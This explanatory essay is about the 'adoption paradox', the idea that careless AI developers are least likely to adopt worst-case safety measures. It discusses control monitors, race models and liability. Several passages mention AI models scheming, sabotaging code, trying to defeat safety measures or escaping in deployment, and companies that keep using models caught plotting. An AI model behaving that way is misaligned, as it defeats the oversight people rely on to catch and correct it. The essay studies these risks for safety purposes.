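# The adoption paradox of worst-case AI safety measures

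## What is the adoption paradox, and which measures does it concern?

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Some of the field's output is advice to governments, but much of the rest consists of measures that developers can build into their systems or working practices, such as tests before release, software that monitors a model's behavior, training methods, and shutdown mechanisms. These measures have no effect until someone uses them, usually the company that builds the AI.

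The adoption paradox is that voluntary adoption of a safety measure is least likely where the measure is most needed. Voluntary adoption means use that no law, court, insurer or supplier requires. Despite the name, the paradox involves no contradiction. It arises because the same neglect that makes a developer dangerous also makes it unlikely to adopt safeguards. A neglectful developer is a company that gives little weight to catastrophic risk and accepts only safety measures that require almost no sacrifice. The problem is most serious when such a company is also a frontier developer, one that builds models at or near the highest current level of capability.

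The adoption paradox is that the AI developers who most need worst-case safety measures are the least willing to adopt them. The term does not appear to be established in AI safety. In business writing, *The AI Adoption Paradox* (Pan, 2026) uses it for the slow spread of AI in fields that stand to gain most from it, such as healthcare. Safety researchers discuss two related problems. The first is the "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) recounts the standard worry that a laboratory with a large safety tax loses business to one without it. The second is the collective-action problem, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes as developers responding reasonably to their own circumstances and together producing a less safe result. Both problems can arise even if every developer wants safety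 equally, whereas the adoption paradox depends on differences between developers.

Set out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some safety measures do most of their good where developers are careless, because careful developers have other protections or avoid the danger in the first place.
2. Careless developers adopt few safety measures of their own accord.
3. Therefore an estimate that takes adoption for granted overstates what such a measure is worth in use.

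Careless developers adopt few safety measures almost by definition. The open questions are how many developers are careless, whether their systems are the ones that could do the damage, and how easy a measure can be made to adopt. The claim about where measures help is narrower than it may look, because an easy test that catches faults in everyone's models is valuable among careful developers too. The conclusion also allows measures to keep some value, and how much depends on how steeply adoption falls as need rises.

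According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited. The argument concerns companies that do not adopt a safety measure even when they know about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. Every relevant company and government learns of it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The article looks for the explanation in the trade-off developers face between safety and performance.

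A company's carelessness can depend on its circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an ordinary market failure in which a company has less reason to pay for preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by outsiders. Competition can add to the problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Company boards are very different from players in a laboratory game, but the result suggests that a developer could be careful while it leads and become neglectful once it falls behind, which would make a record of good behaviour less reassuring than it seems.

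### Worst outcomes and worst conditions

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to the worst outcomes, as with measures meant to limit the harm if control over an AI fails. It can also refer to the worst conditions, as with measures meant to work even when the developer is hurried, incompetent or indifferent.

Work on the worst outcomes comes largely from researchers whose main concern is suffering. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that futures in which an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity might differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and that avoiding the worst of them might be much easier than getting everything right. He called his proposals "fail-safe" measures. Some direct ordinary safety research towards the AI designs whose failure would be worst. Others, which he called "graceful fails", aim to make failure less harmful without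 changing its probability. One example is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the AI's main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. Another is a dummy goal, which researchers give to early systems during testing. It is easy to program, useful for tracking progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes far more intelligent.

Gloor described the adoption paradox in 2016 without naming it. He wrote that graceful fails are easiest to arrange among researchers who know about the risks and are therefore open to safety nets. Where no safety precautions guide the research, the challenge is to get the project to care about the proposal at all. Dummy goals were a tentative way around this, because a researcher who thinks a sudden leap in intelligence is very unlikely might still use a dummy goal if it is convenient for other reasons.

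Gloor's paper also counts "near misses" among the bad scenarios. In these, people who understand the risks try to give an AI good values and get something wrong. He thought near misses might involve more suffering than an AI that nobody controls. If he was right, part of the danger comes from careful developers, who would listen to a warning, so the paradox is weaker for measures against near misses. Tobias Baumann, who writes on the same risks, was less sure. In the discussion under his undated essay *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he replied that a completely misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) could also cause great suffering, either incidentally or in conflict with other AIs. Neither had evidence to settle the question.

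The term "worst-case AI safety" comes from Baumann's essay, where it means technical measures against s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The category is broader than Gloor's fail-safe measures because it includes precautions inside an AI that its makers control successfully. Baumann expected the market to reward alignment, the work of making an AI reliably do what people want, because a powerful system that doesn't do this is of little economic use. He thought economic incentives for precautions against s-risks were unlikely. Even a developer that works hard on reliability may therefore ignore such precautions.

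He also took this neglect as a reason to do the work, because an extra researcher can achieve more in a field that few others will enter. That argument is fair for research but does not apply to adoption, since a developer with no commercial reason to fund a precaution has none to install it either.

Take the backup goal again. In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* Baumann describes a version from Caspar Oesterheld, in which an AI has a second utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) that is more cautious than the first and takes over if the first "fails". Somebody has to decide what counts as failure, test the trigger, and put up with the lost performance if the backup takes over by mistake. A developer that worries about its system's goals might pay for all that. One that has never examined them sees only the expense, and its system is the one more likely to need the backup. (Whether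 the technique would work is a separate doubt. Baumann warned that many of the ideas on his list might prove infeasible, and Gloor, commenting under the introductory essay, later described most of his own 2016 proposals as inapplicable and too "clumsy".)

Some measures for the worst conditions come from research on "AI control", techniques that limit the harm an AI can do even if it tries to get round them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, works on these techniques. For example, if a company lets AI agents write code for its internal systems, a second program can read the record of their work and flag anything that looks like sabotage. A careful company benefits from this monitor, but it may also decline to use a model it has caught plotting. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood thinks his colleagues underrate the possibility that a company will keep using such a model. In *Buck's Shortform*,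 his running thread of short posts, he describes developers who keep deploying obviously scheming models because they are wildly irresponsible or under massive competitive pressure. In such a company, the monitor might be one of the few remaining safeguards. But it needs access to the records, a share of the computing budget and a person who acts on its alerts, and this company has the least interest in providing them.

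The paradox applies to both kinds of measure, for slightly different reasons. Developers lack motivation to adopt precautions against the worst outcomes because the benefits are remote from anything they sell, and to adopt safeguards for the worst conditions because those conditions include their own indifference. A measure can belong to both groups, as a backup goal would if it were cheap enough for an indifferent company to tolerate.

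### Levels of commitment

Shlegeris sketched a scale in his thread and developed it in January 2025 in *Ten people on the inside*. Its four levels make it easier to see how indifferent a developer has to be before the paradox arises.

The "safety case" regime is at the top. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Shlegeris roughly puts the standard at a less than 1% chance that the developer's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries fairly hard to defeat the safety measures. He doubts that developers will hold themselves to this under competitive pressure.

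The next level is the rushed reasonable developer, which cares about the risk but is in too much of a hurry to err on the side of caution. The rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The last level is existential war, in which a combatant considers defeat by its enemy as bad as a takeover by AI.

A developer in the safety-case regime adopts the safety measures it needs. A rushed reasonable developer, as Shlegeris explains in Redwood Research's 2026 post *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, adopts the measures that add the most safety for a given burden. Making a technique less burdensome therefore lowers risk fairly directly. The adoption paradox arises with the rushed unreasonable developer. Reducing the burden still helps there, but the company will accept almost none, so a technique that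 is merely efficient goes unused. Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees whose colleagues will undo their safety measures as soon as those measures get in the way. How much such a group can achieve is a question about technical research. Existential war may be worse still, though a state is then more likely than a company to refuse safety measures.

Political will, meaning how much a company or government is prepared to give up to reduce a risk, falls from one level to the next. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, uses it to rank whole strategies. His Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and about ten years of extra time for safety work. Plan D has a small team inside a company with limited computing power, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's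 guesses, but on his scale the paradox arises at the dangerous end, in Plans D and E.

Adam Scholl, replying in *Buck's Shortform*, objected to calling a company "reasonable" if it builds extremely powerful AI in a hurry. He wanted to distinguish being less disastrous than the alternatives from being reasonable in an absolute sense. Shlegeris answered that the word fits anyone who minimises total risk in their current situation, even if earlier mistakes led to it. He conceded that AI companies would very likely go on misleading people about the absolute level of risk. This makes the scale harder for outsiders to apply, because a neglectful developer can describe itself as a reasonable one in a rush, and the two may look much the same until a measure costs a lot of money.

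### Whose consent a measure needs

Parties other than the company can also bring a measure into use. If the company adopts it, the leadership has to agree and keep agreeing as the downsides appear. Employees who adopt it on their own initiative need only be tolerated. Shlegeris's ten people, for example, have to make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. A government doesn't need the developer's consent, but it needs enough political will to pass a rule and some way of checking compliance. A supplier, such as a chip maker or data centre operator, can set conditions on what it sells if it is willing to lose a customer or if a government compels it to.

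Some writers think safety plans should not depend on the developer's consent. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that fails when the head of an AI company refuses "is no plan at all". It advises policymakers to consult people who know how to make chips, build data centres and monitor foreign compliance. It reasons that if one company stopped, another would build the same dangerous system. This argument is strong if the aim is a worldwide halt, but weaker when applied to a modest safeguard, which can lower the risk from one company's systems whatever the others do.

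There is also a case for making safety measures voluntary. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) warns that heavy rules could make new technology too risky to invest in, and proposes that participants in a race commit to safe procedures to signal their intentions to one another. Such a signal is useful among developers that want to be safe but doubt their rivals. A developer that does not care about safety has less reason to make the commitment or keep it.

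Outside pressure changes which measures a developer adopts, as well as how many. According to Redwood Research's 2026 post, a company that acts to quiet its internal critics will choose whatever quiets them and demands the least of it. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and regulators have to pick measures in advance, partly based on how easy they are to verify. An excellent safeguard that is hard to inspect may lose out to a mediocre one that fits on a checklist. In the same post, Shlegeris nevertheless says he has become less attached to the idea of a few employees with techniques that demand little of the company, and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices.

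Four routes do not rest on the developer's goodwill:

- Regulation makes a measure a legal duty, preferably through a common rule, which binds every competing developer at once.
- Control of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need for training and operation) makes access to hardware depend on safe conduct.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, so that neglect carries a price.
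- Insurance puts an insurer in a position to charge more for risky conduct or to refuse cover.

Insurance belongs on this list only where a law or a business partner requires it. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police each other. But a neglectful developer could stay out unless membership were mandatory.

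## How much value does a measure lose when those who need it most adopt it least?

A rough estimate of a safety measure's value is the risk it would remove multiplied by the chance that developers will use it. This works if the two are unrelated. If adoption falls as need rises, the estimate is too high, by an amount we can calculate with basic probability theory.

Let N be the risk of catastrophe that a measure removes if developers adopt it, in percentage points, and let A be the chance that they adopt it. Nobody knows how careful developers will turn out to be, so both quantities vary across possible worlds. E[N] and E[A] are their averages, with each world weighted by its probability. The reduction in risk to expect from the measure is the average of N multiplied by A, or E[N·A]. Covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, has this definition:

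Cov(N, A) = E[(N − E[N]) · (A − E[A])]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[N·A] − E[N]·E[A] on the right-hand side, and rearranging gives:

E[N·A] = E[N]·E[A] + Cov(N, A)

The rough estimate is the first term, E[N]·E[A], and the covariance corrects it. In the adoption paradox, the covariance is negative because adoption tends to be below average in the worlds where the measure would remove an above-average amount of risk. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an example from Greenblatt, who expected safety cases written to a less conservative standard to have fairly small effects on what companies do, "especially for relatively less responsible companies".

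The size of the correction depends on how much N and A each vary and how closely they are related. If all developers are about equally likely to adopt a measure, the covariance is close to zero no matter how dangerous the worst developers are.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. There are three possible worlds, and the measure halves the risk of catastrophe wherever developers adopt it.

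| | Careful world | Mixed world | Neglectful world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the measure | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| Risk removed if developers adopt it (N) | 1 point | 7.5 points | 25 points |
| Chance of adoption (A) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Possible gain, weighted by probability | 0.5 points | 2.25 points | 5 points |
| Actual gain, weighted by probability | 0.45 points | 1.125 points | 0.5 points |

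Full adoption would remove an average of 7.75 percentage points of risk, and the average chance of adoption is 62%. Multiplying these averages gives 4.8 points, but adding up the last row gives the true figure of 2.1 points. The covariance is therefore about −2.7 points, and the rough estimate is more than double the true figure. The neglectful world accounts for about 65% of the possible gain but only 24% of the actual gain. If adoption were 60% in every world, the measure would remove about 4.7 points, even though average adoption would be slightly lower.

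The average adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a measure achieves. Weighting adoption by the risk at stake in each world gives 27% instead of 62%. Raising adoption by ten percentage points in the neglectful world removes half a point of risk, ten times as much as the same increase in the careful world. That half point is also slightly more than the measure's whole contribution in the careful world. Someone choosing between two designs for a measure should ask how likely a neglectful developer is to use each one, and should mostly ignore how popular the designs are with careful developers.

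The example is also a little too generous, because it assumes that a neglectful developer would use the measure as well as anyone else. A company might install a monitor and never read its alerts. If the measure cut the risk in the neglectful world by a tenth instead of a half, that world would contribute 0.1 points and the total would fall to about 1.7.

### When the loss is small and when it is large

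The table keeps the three worlds but changes the adoption rates to show how much the loss depends on the kind of measure. The last row instead keeps the original adoption rates and assumes a measure that does nothing in the careful and mixed worlds. These figures are also illustrative.

| Measure | Adoption: careful, mixed, neglectful | Product of averages (points) | True figure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
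| Original example | 90%, 50%, 10% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Nearly free | 95%, 90%, 80% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Improves a careless developer's product most | 60%, 70%, 80% | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Outsiders apply it | 60%, 60%, 60% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Expensive | 90%, 20%, 1% | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| Useful only in the neglectful world | 90%, 50%, 10% | 3.1 | 0.5 |

For a measure that is almost no burden to adopt, the paradox reduces the estimated value by about 7%. Such measures are hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that developers can ever be cautious without losing time. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a security expert named Coral advises an investor in a careless start-up. She argues that any unusually fast way of doing something cautiously can be turned into an even faster way of doing it incautiously. For a wholly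 new kind of system, she expects robust design to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Her argument is about building a whole system securely, though, and a monitor that a company can add in an afternoon might still be a small enough burden.

A measure that improves the product can even reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose a tool for catching sabotage by an AI also catches ordinary bugs. A sloppy company has more bugs, so it might want the tool more than a careful one. *Different senses of alignment by default* describes a broader hope that ordinary market incentives to build safe and useful products are enough to keep dangerously misaligned systems off the market. The essay gives this view a low but non-negligible probability and describes it as least plausible for the catastrophic, diffuse or delayed harms that worst-case measures mostly address.

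When outsiders apply a measure, the developer's attitude no longer affects whether it is adopted, so the covariance is zero. This holds only if outsiders act as readily in bad worlds as in good ones, which may not be true of governments.

The paradox removes most of the value of the measures in the last two lines of the table. The expensive measure loses about three quarters of its estimated value. The measure that is useful only in the neglectful world loses 84%. It has no gains elsewhere to offset the loss, so its true value is 10/62 of the rough estimate, the ratio of adoption in the neglectful world to average adoption.

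### The break-even adoption rate

A defender of worst-case work can accept all of this and reply that the stakes are large enough to make up for poor adoption. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse. Bostrom estimated that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million human lives. Even with 10% adoption, the measure cuts risk in the neglectful world by half a percentage point, which is 500,000 times that reduction.

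So poor adoption doesn't make a worst-case measure worthless. But the same enormous stakes multiply the value of every other way of reducing the risk, and they cancel out when someone has to choose between projects. What matters is how the worst-case measure compares with the best alternative use of the same money and effort. If the bad world has probability p, the measure would remove n points of risk there, and the alternative would remove V points overall, the worst-case measure is the better choice when adoption in the bad world exceeds

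a* = V / (p·n)

At the adoption rates of the original example, a measure that halves the risk only in the careful and mixed worlds removes about 1.6 points. A measure that halves the risk only in the neglectful world would remove 5 points under full adoption, so it needs an adoption rate of about 32% to match. At 10%, it removes only 0.5 points. A more powerful technique would not close the gap by itself, because even one that eliminated all the risk in the neglectful world would need an adoption rate of about 16%.

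The calculation changes if some catastrophes are worse than others. Gloor and Baumann care most about outcomes with vast amounts of suffering, and might reasonably count these as many times worse than an ordinary catastrophe. If the catastrophes in the neglectful world are k times as bad as those elsewhere, the break-even rate falls to V / (k·p·n). The worst-case measure then wins at 10% adoption if k is above about 3.2, and at 1% adoption if k is above about 32, but at zero adoption it loses whatever k is. For someone who thinks the worst outcomes are a thousand times worse, the break-even rate is only about 0.03%. But the decision then depends on whether adoption would be 1% or 0.01%, and nobody can tell those apart in advance.

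k could also be less than one for people whose main concern is to secure a good long-term future. Trammell points out that a future in which someone has averted a particular catastrophe may be worth more or less than the average future. For example, a successful effort to prevent a nuclear war suggests that war was a serious possibility and that the world may be inherently disposed towards violence. By the same reasoning, a world that narrowly survives its neglectful developers might handle its later problems neglectfully too.

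*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes a related calculation about when advanced AI will arrive. It separates a scenario's probability from its leverage, meaning the good that a given strategy can be expected to do if the scenario comes true. It estimates that the future after an avoided AI takeover is worth about 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, mainly because the faster scenario carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. At the upper end of that range, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This weakens the argument that very short timelines deserve priority because they are riskier and more neglected. Forethought calls this a rough note and has limited confidence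 in its methods, and the scenarios differ in timing, not in how careful developers are. But if a rescued future in the neglectful world were similarly worth only two thirds as much as one elsewhere, the break-even adoption rate would rise from about 32% to about 47%.

### Which worlds to plan for

Most of the published debate about whether to plan for pessimistic or intermediate worlds focuses on how much an extra unit of effort could help, with little discussion of adoption. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) supposes that the odds of success follow a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the gap between how much progress researchers have made and how hard the problem is. Progress then helps most in the middle of the curve. If P is the probability of catastrophe, the slope is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. An extra unit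 of progress is therefore worth about 25 times as much in a world where catastrophe is as likely as not as in one that is nearly safe or nearly doomed.

Under this argument, which worlds to focus on depends on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Many prominent researchers put the overall probability well below 50%, so they have a reason to concentrate on worlds worse than they expect. Anyone who puts it above 50% should aim at worlds better than they expect, so the argument doesn't support always planning for the worst.

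Yudkowsky's dialogue is about a project near the low end of the curve. The start-up is building drones that buy and sell goods, and its head, Mr. Topaz, has no interest in security and wants nothing that would slow him down. The investor asks Coral to start with the less demanding suggestions, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral thinks that if everyone is very tactful, they might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which would make success five times as likely but leave a chance that still rounds to zero. If a project started with a 15% chance, Coral says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

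The worked example avoids this problem by setting the neglectful world's risk at 50%, the most favourable point on the curve, and by assuming that the measure halves the risk everywhere. Suppose instead that the measure halves the odds of catastrophe and that the neglectful world starts at 99%. The risk there falls only to about 98%. This one-point gain is about the same as in the careful world, even before allowing for poor adoption. The case for worst-case measures therefore depends heavily on whether neglect leaves the world at even odds or almost certain disaster, and researchers disagree about that.

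Adoption can change which world a researcher should plan for, even when the neglectful world is at 50%. Multiplying each world's probability by P(1 − P) gives 0.050 for the neglectful world, 0.038 for the mixed world and 0.010 for the careful world, so a researcher who ignored adoption would plan for the neglectful one. Multiplying again by the adoption rates gives 0.005, 0.019 and 0.009 respectively. The mixed world is now the best target, at almost four times the figure for the neglectful world, which is the lowest of the three.

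*Different senses of alignment by default* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It recommends concentrating on "affectable worlds", where human choices make the most difference, and multiplies each world's probability by the value and tractability (feasibility) of an intervention there. In the easiest worlds, AI turns out safe without special effort, so extra work is largely wasted. In the hardest, only radical limits on AI development would be enough, and these would be immensely difficult to coordinate and enforce. In the intermediate worlds, research, regulation and a stronger safety culture inside companies are both necessary and likely to be enough. The essay puts the probability of these worlds somewhat below 50% but still favours planning for them, and it warns that policies designed for the hardest worlds could do harm in them. Adoption fits naturally into the tractability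 term, as long as it is estimated separately for each world.

The best counterargument comes from cryptography. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes that cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does. They do this because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions, but not vice versa. In AI safety, the strength of this argument depends on which assumption is pessimistic. A technique designed for a developer that will spend almost nothing on safety should also suit a more generous one, so it tends to spread easily. A technique designed for an extremely cunning AI may work against a less cunning one, but if the extra protection makes it expensive, fewer developers will use it, possibly only the careful ones, however cunning their AI actually is.

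A planner can also prepare for more than one world. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises Google's safety plan of April 2025, which it rates the best from any frontier company, for depending on at least eight conditions all holding. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. The post argues for several plans that cover one another's failures, and for legislation requiring companies to prepare for a list of possible scenarios. Adoption is another such condition, and plans that all need a willing developer would fail together in the neglectful world.

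## Why might the least careful developer be the one that matters most?

The least careful developer could matter most even if competition gave it no advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five companies, and that in a given year four of them each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the fifth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If the fifth company became as careful as the others, that would fall to about 5%, whereas making the other four perfectly safe would only lower it to 20%.

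Competition could make this worse through selection, in which the contest tends to pick a careless winner. Precautions take time, so a developer that skips them may finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this claim about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. Selection differs from a race to the bottom, the collective-action problem among developers. In a race to the bottom, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, the companies keep similar relative positions, so they all become more dangerous but none gets ahead by being careless. Much of the theory on AI races supports the race to the bottom better than it supports selection.

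### A race between equally worried teams

An early formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
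3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions cost speed. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, cutting precautions can easily decide the race.

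The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives:

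s = µ / (e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team lowers the safety level to 1/3 and raises the risk to 67%.

If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.6. The other team could match that score only by taking no precautions, but an AI built that way is certain to cause a disaster, so the team has nothing to gain by trying. The leader wins, with a 70% risk of disaster. If a third team with a capability of 0.8 joins, the leader's advantage shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

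There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c / (e·n − e + 1), again up to 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
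| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A third team increases the risk in every case shown. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

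In every case, it is safest for teams to know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. Whether it is worse for them to know only their own position or everybody's depends on how much they dislike losing to each other. This complicates the usual advice that rivals should be more open.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, all teams fear disaster equally, and the most capable team wins in every equilibrium. When teams know only their own capabilities, more capable teams take more care, so the winner is at least as careful as any team it beats. The model describes a race to the bottom on safety, but showing that competition favours careless teams would require a further assumption.

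### Adding a team that ignores the risk

The missing assumption is that teams differ in how much they care about safety. Under the same scoring rule, if one of two teams always insists on total safety and the other never takes precautions, the neglectful team always wins when µ is 1. It wins 87.5% of the time when µ is 2, and only about 60% of the time when µ is 10. Carelessness therefore decides the race only if the speed lost to precautions is large compared with the ordinary differences between developers in talent, money and hardware.

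A neglectful team can also do damage without winning. Suppose that enmity, e, is 0.5, everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Against a rival that fears disaster, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6, because the rival would not want to take the risk needed to overtake. A rival that ignores disaster drops all its precautions, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay in front. The careful team still wins, but the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, just as it would if enmity had risen to its maximum.

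This seems a more plausible reason for concern than selection alone, because it requires only that the neglectful developer be close enough to threaten the leader and that the leader know it.

### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

A developer can also be careless because it underestimates the risks. In auction theory, the winner's curse is the tendency of the highest bidder to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them, deters only companies that expect to cause harm, so the most enthusiastic developers may be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate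 the risks, probably by a lot because the risks are so large and uncertain. He proposes compulsory insurance as part of the remedy.

Neither article offers data, but the statistical point is sound. Suppose the true risk of deploying a system is 10%, and developers' estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lower of two estimates averages about 8.3%, the lowest of five 6.5%, and the lowest of ten 5.4%. If the most optimistic developer always goes first, it acts on an estimate that is too low, even though developers as a group have no bias.

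How well this describes the AI industry depends on what puts a developer in front. If access to chips matters more than willingness to take risks, the leading developer's risk estimate could fall anywhere in the range. Some systems may also be more dangerous than others, so the developer with the lowest estimate might have the safest system. The curse is strongest when the systems are similar and the estimates vary widely, which is at least possible for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has yet observed.

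*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the least cautious actor's influence the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, where Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave it a narrower meaning. They imagined several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth goes ahead.

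The two curses have the same structure, because in both the most optimistic estimate determines what happens. They differ in motive. A bidder in an auction wants a gain for itself, whereas the twentieth nation is trying to help. The unilateralist's curse also needs no race or prize, only enough agents. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

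P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each agent judges it with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the action to be beneficial. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten.

An AI company that overestimates its safety for the sake of profit resembles the bidder, and one that sincerely believes its system will benefit humanity resembles the twentieth nation. A company that doesn't care about catastrophe resembles neither, because it may already understand the risk. Better evidence of danger could change how a mistaken developer behaves, but it would have little effect on an indifferent one.

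Both curses are avoidable in principle. A rational bidder estimates what the item is worth assuming that everyone else valued it less, and lowers its bid. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to well-meaning agents. In their example, an action's value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the errors in the agents' evidence vary as much as the value itself. Each agent should then act only if its evidence suggests a value above 0.54 when two agents could act, and above 1 when four could. A developer about to release a system could similarly ask what it would mean if every rival thought the system too dangerous. But this precaution is also voluntary, and the developers most likely to take it are those already inclined to doubt themselves.

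The broader remedy is a "principle of conformity" under which agents hold back from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes, as an objection, that Bostrom and his co-authors concede the historical record does not support this principle. That is a good reason to doubt a general rule against acting alone. It is less reassuring about an irreversible catastrophe, since the benefits of past unilateral acts do not show that humanity could recover from it.

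### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a possible catastrophe might make no difference to whether a reckless developer hesitates. His model is a pre-emption game, in which each player chooses when to act and fears that the other will act first.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let W be the value of deploying first, L the value of coming second, p the probability of catastrophe and D its cost to each player. Deploying first is worth W − p·D. Waiting is worth L − p·D, because a catastrophe the rival causes is just as bad. The difference is W − L, which does not depend on D. If W is 10, L is 0, p is 10% and D is 200, deploying first is worth −10 and waiting is worth −20. Both players rush to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did.

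Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though the expected result is negative. The region widens as D grows, because a larger D gives more deployments a negative expected result without making anyone less eager to go first. In his model, making the deployer privately liable or sharing the prize can lead players to hold back again.

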